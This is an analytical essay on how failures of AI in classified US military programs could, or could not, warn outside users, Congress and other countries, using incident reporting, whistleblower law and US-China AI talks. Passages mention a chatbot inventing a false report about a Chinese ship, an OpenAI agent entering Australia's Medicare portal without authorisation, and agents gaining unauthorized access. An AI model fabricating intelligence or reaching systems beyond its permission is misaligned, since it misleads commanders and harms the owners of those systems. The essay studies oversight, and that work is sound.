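A reporting program also needs people to run it. In October 2026 GAO reviewed the oversight of military AI, surveying ten projects about risk and monitoring, and found that only three of ten oversight posts were filled. Ten projects are too few to give a failure rate for the whole department, but with seven posts empty, a program that asked everyone to report more would send those reports to an organization already short of staff.

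The department's inspector general can investigate without waiting for a new law, and service members and employees can complain to that office. But the office is less independent in secret matters. Federal law lets the secretary of defense stop an audit or investigation that needs access to operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. This helps explain why Senators Warner, Reed and Coons asked for unrestricted access to the records of the ship incident.

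The National Security Act already requires intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities, including any "significant intelligence failure". The false report on the Chinese ship looks like one. But the agencies decide what is significant, and they may have seen this error as a success because officers caught it before the boarding.

Members of Congress get access to classified information because they hold office, but their staff need clearances. Congressional inquiries helped explain the Patriot and NORAD failures, but a committee with a handful of cleared staff cannot inspect thousands of model logs. It is better placed to make an agency explain why it has not corrected a fault that someone else found.

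### How people with secrets can reach Congress

Service members have a legal right to communicate with members of Congress and inspectors general, as long as the communication is lawful. Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. They first take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

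A serious deficiency in an intelligence activity can count as an urgent concern, so a pattern of false AI reports might qualify. But a complaint reaches Congress on time only if officials follow the law's timetable. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it only after the dispute had become public.

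Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code separately protects employees of defense contractors. A company may not dismiss or demote them for telling a member of Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about gross mismanagement of a contract, a related violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This partly fills the gap in the House proposal, but it does not cover disclosures about work for intelligence agencies or give employees any new right to disclose classified information. Many ordinary software faults would also not qualify as gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger.

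Executive Order 14438 of 20 November 2026 affects what contractors may tell Congress. An order cannot repeal a statute, so contractor employees would keep the protection of section 4701 whatever limits the president set. The president's position is stronger for classified information, because section 4701 adds no protection for disclosing it. Companies may be more cautious than the law requires, since they depend on the executive branch for contracts and clearances. An engineer who won a case after several years could still have lost a career in classified work.

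The constitutional argument over such limits is much older than the order. In 1998 the Justice Department told Congress that the president's control over national security information covers what executive branch employees disclose to lawmakers. On this view, an employee who goes straight to a committee makes a decision that belongs to the president, who alone can see all the possible harm. Congress responded in the findings of the 1998 act that it has its own "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch. If only the president could decide what Congress learned, an administration could withhold information about a failure from the institution meant to check it.

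Gillibrand's bill would avoid part of this conflict for AI incidents by having contractors report to the department, which would then notify Congress. This could work even if the president restricted direct contact between companies and lawmakers. But Congress would get the department's version of events, and a company employee who thought the notice was misleading would have to rely on the older protections.

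### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a duty to report serious incidents but exempts military systems. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private companies as well as governments. The act's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

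The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a police force used a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the act would apply to that use. The exemption also doesn't cover a bank's use of a chatbot that is sold to both banks and armies. But if the chatbot failed in an army's secret operation, the act would not require the army to tell the bank's regulator.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers the underlying model. The exemption refers to AI systems, while the act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies build many products on. Developers of the most capable of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer that learned of a fault through military work might therefore have to report it if the same fault caused serious harm in a civilian product. But the developer might not know about the military failure, and secrecy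 law could prevent it from describing what it did know.

The European rules would exclude the Chinese ship for another reason. The act defines a serious incident by its actual consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so near misses do not count. The House panel's text is broader on this point, although its results go to far fewer people.

### What aviation keeps confidential

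In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported the incident to United's internal safety program, which warned the airline's other pilots. The warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

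The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a national reporting system the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports because it had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. NASA analysts read each report and can call the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, send the identifying part of the form back to the reporter, and place reports in a public database. If a hazard needs quick attention, they alert the FAA or others who can correct it.

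The FAA also gives pilots a reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the agency generally imposes no penalty, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. This does not apply to crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or to pilots with a recent record of breaking the rules. The House program has no such rule. With one, an analyst who had trusted a false AI answer in good faith could report it within ten days and avoid discipline for the mistake.

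Reporting to NASA's system is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report. NASA does not verify most accounts, and pilots may play down their own errors. The reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how often those failures happen.

NASA publishes what happened in aviation incidents without identifying who reported them. In a secret program, officials withhold what happened, but the reporter's superiors may know who reported it. An agency could keep the incident secret and still protect the reporter by sending reports to a cleared office that had no role in promotions, discipline or contracts. The official in the House program would belong to the department that makes those decisions.

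The US Air Force already keeps some crash testimony from the public to encourage witnesses to speak candidly to its investigators. After a serious crash, it can run two investigations. Safety investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force uses their findings to prevent another accident, not to punish anyone. A separate accident investigation produces a report for the public and for legal claims. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release confidential witness statements. The Air Force had argued that witnesses would be less honest without a promise of confidentiality.

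Under that arrangement, people outside the Air Force may see a less candid account than the one it uses. In an earlier case, *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the survivor of a bomber crash wanted the Air Force's investigation for a lawsuit against the propeller's manufacturer. A federal appeals court protected the confidential statements but required the Air Force to hand over factual findings by the mechanics who had examined the wreckage, provided that the findings revealed no military secrets.

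## Whether a secret failure can warn anyone else

Confidential testimony and protected reporting channels help people inside an organization learn of a failure. Much more has to happen before the failure becomes a warning sign for people outside. It has to pass six steps:

1. Someone notices it.
2. Someone records it as a failure of the system, and does not put it down to one person's slip or a broken part.
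3. The record reaches people with authority over the system.
4. Someone tells people outside the program.
5. The account is detailed enough for those people to look for the same fault in their own systems.
6. They act on it.

### Where the warnings stopped

| Failure | Noticed | Recorded as a system failure | Reported upward | Released outside | Usable detail | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
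| False report on the Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | By a leak | Some | No known case |
| Patriot clock error, before the Dhahran attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | To Patriot users | No | Too late |
| Tornado shootdown, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 14 months | Mostly | Yes, by Britain |
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | Yes | Officially as a faulty fuel channel | Yes | A new rule, without the reason | No | Partly |
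| RBMK control rods, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes | To other plants | Unclear | No |
| NORAD chip, 1980 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within days | Yes | Yes, by the Air Force |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | In May | In July | In July | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Secrecy rules directly limit what can be released and in how much detail, and need-to-know rules can also keep a record from the superior who should see it. But information about several of these failures stalled among people who were allowed to have it, including OpenAI's staff and the designers of the Soviet reactor.

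The table contains only failures that outsiders eventually heard about, so it cannot show how often secret failures become warnings. Nobody outside the programs can count the failures that stayed inside them.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured how often failures in secret programs pass each step, but invented probabilities can show how the steps combine. Each figure below is the chance that a failure passes a step after passing all the earlier ones, so multiplying the figures gives the chance that it passes all six.

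| Step | Under secrecy | With full release and full detail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recorded as a system failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reported upward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Released outside | 0.1 | 1 |
| Described in usable detail | 0.5 | 1 |
| Acted on | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **All six** | **0.003, or 0.3%** | **0.06, or 6%** |

When failures are kept secret, three in 1,000 lead someone outside the program to correct a system. Releasing every reported failure in full raises that to 60. The other 940 still lead to no outside correction, because someone missed them, misrecorded them, kept them from superiors or ignored the warning.

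Better reporting inside a program does little by itself. If the chances of recording and reporting a failure each rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of the failure warning anyone else would be about 1% under secrecy, and about 19% if there were also full release.

The comparison assumes that opening up a program does not change how people behave at the other steps. Publicity might discourage people from reporting failures, as the Air Force argued about its crash witnesses. If it halved the chances of both recording and reporting a failure, full release would lead to a correction 1.5% of the time, still five times the rate under secrecy. Publicity could also increase the gain by adding pressure to act.

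### How little silence shows

The same figures give the chance that a failure becomes public at all, whether or not the account is useful. Under secrecy it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. With full release it is 20%. If a program has 20 failures, the chance that none of them becomes public is:

- under secrecy, 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%
- with full release, 0.80²⁰ ≈ 1%

Suppose an outsider thinks a program is equally likely to have had 20 failures or none, and then hears of no failures. Under full release, the probability of 20 failures drops from 50% to about 1%. Under secrecy it drops only to 40%, so the outsider has learned very little.

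This calculation assumes that the 20 failures are independent, which is doubtful when a single supervisor or classification guide determines what happens to all of them. In the extreme case, either all 20 become public or none do, and the chance that none do rises to 98% under secrecy and 80% with full release. One of CNN's sources said that AI errors like the one about the Chinese ship were not isolated, and the lack of other public examples is almost no evidence against that claim.

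### The argument that secret failures cannot warn others

The case for pessimism can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. People correct their own systems after someone else's failure only if they learn what went wrong.
2. People outside a secret program learn what went wrong there only if officials release an account or someone leaks one.
3. Officials rarely release such accounts, and leaks leave out what other people would need to know.

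*Conclusion:* failures in secret programs cannot lead people elsewhere to correct their systems.

The conclusion is too strong, because premises about what rarely happens cannot show that something never happens. The weaker conclusion that secret failures seldom warn anyone else would still be troubling, and it depends on how accurate each premise is.

People can benefit from a correction without learning the reason for it, as users of the JFrog software patched after the Hugging Face break-in can. This works when the correction is in the software, but works badly when people have to follow an unexplained rule under pressure, as the operators at Chernobyl had to.

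The second premise does not account for the chance that outsiders will find the same fault themselves. Commercial chatbots have far more users than their classified versions, and those users run into invented facts every day, so a bank can learn that chatbots make things up without hearing it from Special Operations Command. Outsiders are less likely to find a fault that depends on something peculiar to the secret program, such as a model connecting an intercepted message to a public shipping record.

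The historical evidence for the third premise is mixed. Outsiders got useful accounts of the Dhahran and NORAD failures, but those failures had killed people or set off military alerts, and Congress wanted answers. A model that gives a false answer in a classified office usually does neither, so officials face less pressure to explain the error.

### Leaks

A secret failure can reach the public without permission, as it did when people talked to CNN about the Chinese ship. But someone has to know about the failure, think it important and accept the risk of prosecution. People are much more likely to take that risk over an armed boarding that officers called off at the last moment than over a model that ranks documents badly for months.

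AI may also make leaks rarer. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Ashley Deeks's 2025 book on AI and national security, suggests that AI weakens leaks and disagreements between agencies as checks on secret decisions. One likely reason is that software takes over work from people who might have objected or leaked. The excerpt also warns that unusually few officials can judge whether an AI system works well, which limits how many could recognize a failure and leak it.

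Leaked accounts also tend to lack detail. Suppose leaks tripled the chance of release in the worked example, from 0.1 to 0.3, but only 20% of the accounts were usable. The chance of a correction elsewhere would be 0.36%, barely above the original 0.3%. Leaks that reveal a failure but not what to check therefore do little to weaken the pessimistic argument.

### Developers as carriers of lessons

A company that supplies similar models to the military and the public could fix both after either one fails. This is probably the most promising way around secrecy, because the failure does not have to be made public.

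Suppose an employee with a clearance sees a model invent a connection between two records that do not match. The employee cannot take the records out of the building but might get permission to tell colleagues, in general terms, to test the model on conflicting records. The colleagues write fictional examples, reproduce the fault in the commercial version and retrain it. Hospitals and banks then get a better model without hearing about the operation. Anthropic's commercial safeguards came to use the NNSA's list of nuclear indicators, which drew on secret tests, in much the same way, though government staff had written that list to be shared. No developer is publicly known to have fixed a commercial model this way after a failure in a classified operation.

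Several ordinary obstacles could keep the lessons of a secret failure from reaching anyone else. The military may run the model on its own network, where the company's engineers never see the conversations. If an engineer does see them, any write-up of the fault starts out classified too. The military may also have connected the model to its own databases or changed it so much that the commercial version behaves differently. Lessons can also be lost when a contract ends. Anthropic's classified work moved to other suppliers in 2026, and lessons known only to Anthropic's cleared staff would not have moved with it.

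Even a developer that fixes its own model may have commercial reasons not to tell its rivals. Deeks hopes that technology companies can act as a check on secret programs, because the government needs their expertise and infrastructure. Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's liberty and national security program, is skeptical of this in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), her review of Deeks's book. She notes Deeks's own warning that companies might misrepresent how well their systems work or refuse to share data, and adds that AI companies have pushed hard for the government to adopt their products.

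The later dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives each of them some support. The company insisted on limits and then lost its classified work. But Patel's doubt is about whether companies will restrain the government. Repairing a shared model requires less of them, because they can sell a more reliable product to everyone.

### Corrections ordered by cleared officials

An official with enough access and authority can correct many systems without telling the public. Inside the government, this could work better than publicity, because an order binds people who might ignore a newspaper article.

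But the official has to understand the failure. According to the Miller Center excerpt, many officials freely admitted in interviews with staff of the National Security Commission on AI that they did not understand basic AI concepts. The commission finished its work in 2021, before chatbots spread through the government, so officials may have learned a good deal since. Senior officials still have to judge technologies that did not exist when they were educated, and the excerpt cites former Navy secretary Richard Danzig's view that most of them do not keep up.

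Officials who understand a failure may still prefer to wait, as the designers of the Soviet reactor did. Their orders also reach only the organizations they control. A hospital that runs the same model gets neither an order nor an explanation, so this remedy can make secret programs safer while leaving everyone else exposed to the same failure.

### Summaries that reach outsiders

The US government has published more about some secret programs than outsiders once expected. Patel gives the example of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to review government requests for surveillance. Congress required officials to consider declassifying any of the court's opinions that contained a new or significant interpretation of the law. Officials blacked out parts of the opinions, but the public still learned how some surveillance programs worked and whether agencies had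 followed the rules.

Patel wants similar releases for AI. A national security memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to make annual lists of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety. It did not provide for publishing the lists, so she proposes that agencies review them for declassification or publish unclassified summaries.

The surveillance court is an imperfect model for technical warnings. Its opinions already set out their reasoning in writing, and most readers want to know what the law allows. An engineer wants to know the conditions in which a model fails, and officials may black out those details. An annual list of systems would not help much either, unless it also described their failures.

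A sanitized summary can warn others only if someone is required to write it, it describes the conditions that trigger the fault, and it reaches people with similar systems. The Patriot office's 1991 message left out those conditions.

### Deeks's checks on the double black box

Deeks explained in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that outsiders cannot see how officials in a secret program reach a decision, and the officials cannot fully see how an AI model reaches its recommendation. Anyone checking the decision has to deal with both problems.

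In a review published in July 2025, Patel wrote that members of Congress might not know why an AI-powered weapon had failed, or whether officials had used AI to write an important intelligence report, and so might not know which incidents to investigate. The false report on the Chinese ship closely fits this description. There is no public sign that Congress knew about it before CNN's story.

Deeks proposes several checks, which would help at different steps:

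| Proposed check | Where it would help most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A law governing high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law for covert action | Reporting upward | Congress would have to agree on it |
| Regular reports to Congress on the use of AI | Reporting upward | Officials would need rules on which events to report |
| A joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff | Understanding the reports | Members may not want to slow a race with China |
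| Review of high-risk tools by several agencies | Noticing faults before deployment | The executive branch would be checking itself |
| An expert board with access to secrets | Recording and reporting | It would need a broad mission and enough money |
| Public explanations of how the military tests and uses AI | Release | Agencies could publish empty statements |

Patel raises a practical objection to the reporting proposals. Laws on covert action and war powers deal with separate events, such as an operation or a deployment of troops, but an AI system that supports commanders may run all day, and Congress would have to decide which of its outputs matter. The House incident program partly answers this by defining "incident" and "vulnerability", although officials would still have to decide whether an event fits either definition.

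Most of Deeks's proposals don't go far enough to warn outsiders. Her aim is to make the government obey the law, act competently and justify its decisions. A secret report that led Congress to end an unlawful program would serve that aim even if no bank or hospital learned what had gone wrong. The expert board could do more for outsiders if it were required to publish. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a possible model for it, has access to classified information and has already issued a report on airport facial recognition.

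### Military AI as an "abnormal" technology

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point writing in his own name, gives reasons why military failures may lead to fewer corrections even before anyone classifies them. He starts from the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal" technology that will spread gradually because institutions are cautious and new systems are costly to adopt. They make an exception for military AI, and Sullivan tries to explain why.

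Part of his explanation is that the military rewards speed. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It also orders a review of resources for exercises that fail to make meaningful use of AI. This gives commanders a reason to record a bad result as a training problem and keep using the tool.

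The harm from failure also tends to fall on other people. A company that buys a bad hiring tool may have to pay the applicants it wronged. But when a weapons project fails, taxpayers lose the money, and when a weapon fails in combat, soldiers and civilians may die.

Sullivan's most important point for the six steps is that people may never notice a military failure. A judge can check whether a chatbot invented a legal case, but after a strike the military may be unable to establish who was in the building. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and found that confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, was a recurring problem. Declassification cannot release a failure that nobody has detected. If the chance of noticing a failure in the worked example fell from 0.8 to 0.4, full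 release would produce corrections in only 3% of cases.

One of Sullivan's own examples counts against his argument. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" program lets foreign companies try weapons in combat and sends them performance data almost immediately. Sullivan uses it to show how companies pass risk to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, which is a serious objection, but it also shows that a country at war can send lessons to its suppliers quickly when it wants to. He also draws too sharp a contrast with civilian life, since civilian failures can stay hidden too, as the OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal did.

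Sullivan wants legal requirements to shape the design of military AI, and oversight bodies that can work under secrecy. Designing to legal requirements is valuable because it does not depend on learning from a failure. The oversight bodies would have the same limits as Deeks's checks unless they could also warn people outside the government.

### What defenders of secrecy can reply

Apart from the danger of showing an enemy a weakness, defenders of secrecy can argue that it matters who hears about a fault first. A government that controls the information can tell the developer, fix its own systems and only then consider a wider release. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, reporting them to the maker before publishing.

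The argument for keeping a fault secret is strong between its discovery and its repair, and weaker afterward. GAO publicly described the Patriot clock error a year after the Army had corrected the software, when the information was of little use to Iraq. But many faults in AI models have no complete repair. Developers can make a model invent facts less often but can't promise that it will stop, so a rule that keeps faults secret until they are fixed could keep this kind secret indefinitely.

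For those faults, the question is whether an enemy would gain more from the information than other users would. An enemy would learn little from hearing that a chatbot had misread a cargo list, because such errors are well known. But intercepted messages in the same conversation could be very valuable to the enemy. Withholding the messages is therefore much easier to justify than withholding the type of error.

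### Whether public warnings bring correction

Some writers on AI risk doubt that even a fully public warning sign, which they usually call a "warning shot", would bring much correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave an early version of this doubt in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He wrote that people who hear a fire alarm learn not only that there is a fire but also that everyone else knows, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent signal before AI became as capable as people.

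He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those sitting alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two of the experimenters' assistants sat in the room and ignored it.

Secrecy about AI failures may do harm beyond withholding facts. An official who reads a classified account of a failure may not know how many others have read it or whether they are worried. If ten developers each receive a private warning, each may wait for the others to slow down. A public report at least lets each developer know that its rivals have the same information.

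Evidence from 2026 supports both the skeptics and their critics. The public failure at Hugging Face led to technical corrections: after the break-in, OpenAI changed its monitoring, and security organizations issued advice. The response from governments was less clear. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI.

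Trump gave no details about these guardrails, but he had opposed new rules and changed his public position within two months. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that growing technology outages in the United States had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing suggests that visible trouble may have influenced him, but nobody has shown that it did.

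Even if the skeptics are right, their doubts do not support secrecy. If people acted on only 3% of the usable warnings they received, instead of 30%, full release would lead to a correction in 0.6% of cases and secrecy in 0.03%. Both rates would be very low, but openness would still produce 20 times as many corrections.

The two sides may also have different corrections in mind. A company can change a password or add an alert at little cost, but delaying a profitable model is expensive, and a company that delays alone may lose customers to its rivals. A public failure could therefore readily prompt cheap fixes without prompting the expensive ones that writers such as Yudkowsky are concerned with.

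### Warnings between the United States and China

Allies can warn each other about failures, as Israel did in 1991 when it shared its Patriot missile data with the United States. Rivals have more reason to withhold warnings. When Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign specialists in Vienna, they left out the fault in the control rods.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists the channel and a regular AI dialogue, and says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House announced the same channel and called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

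US and Chinese officials had already held similar talks in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described talks in September 2026 as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. The Geneva arrangement did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

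On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

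In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

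The false report on the Chinese ship would probably have met neither standard, because the chatbot did not break into anything and nobody was hurt. To report the error, the United States would have had to tell China that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, an alert might have helped prevent a wider conflict, but the planned military memorandum seems better suited to that than a channel for AI incidents.

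An alert also requires much less information than a lesson. To prevent an escalation, one government has to convince the other quickly that an event was an accident, but to help the other avoid the same accident, it has to explain how the system failed, which could reveal what the system does and how to defeat it. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information. That information may be easiest to protect if the governments exchange only alerts, but then neither would learn much about preventing the next failure.

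After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government had explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement would not have prevented the near miss with the Chinese ship, because people were already involved at every stage.

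Deeks expects international rules for national security AI to resemble the contested norms for cyber operations more than nuclear arms control, according to the description of her Lawfare podcast interview, *The Double Black Box*. Patel also thinks agreement is unlikely soon but points out that international norms often take decades to develop. The UN adopted its main treaty on civil and political rights 18 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the treaty took effect ten years later, once enough countries had joined.

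Experts told VOA that the two governments could begin by exchanging information about their safety practices and recent incidents. They could start with failures that are already public, such as the Hugging Face break-in, without revealing secrets. A fault in a classified military system would be much harder to share, and the other country might hear of it only if the system caused damage there.
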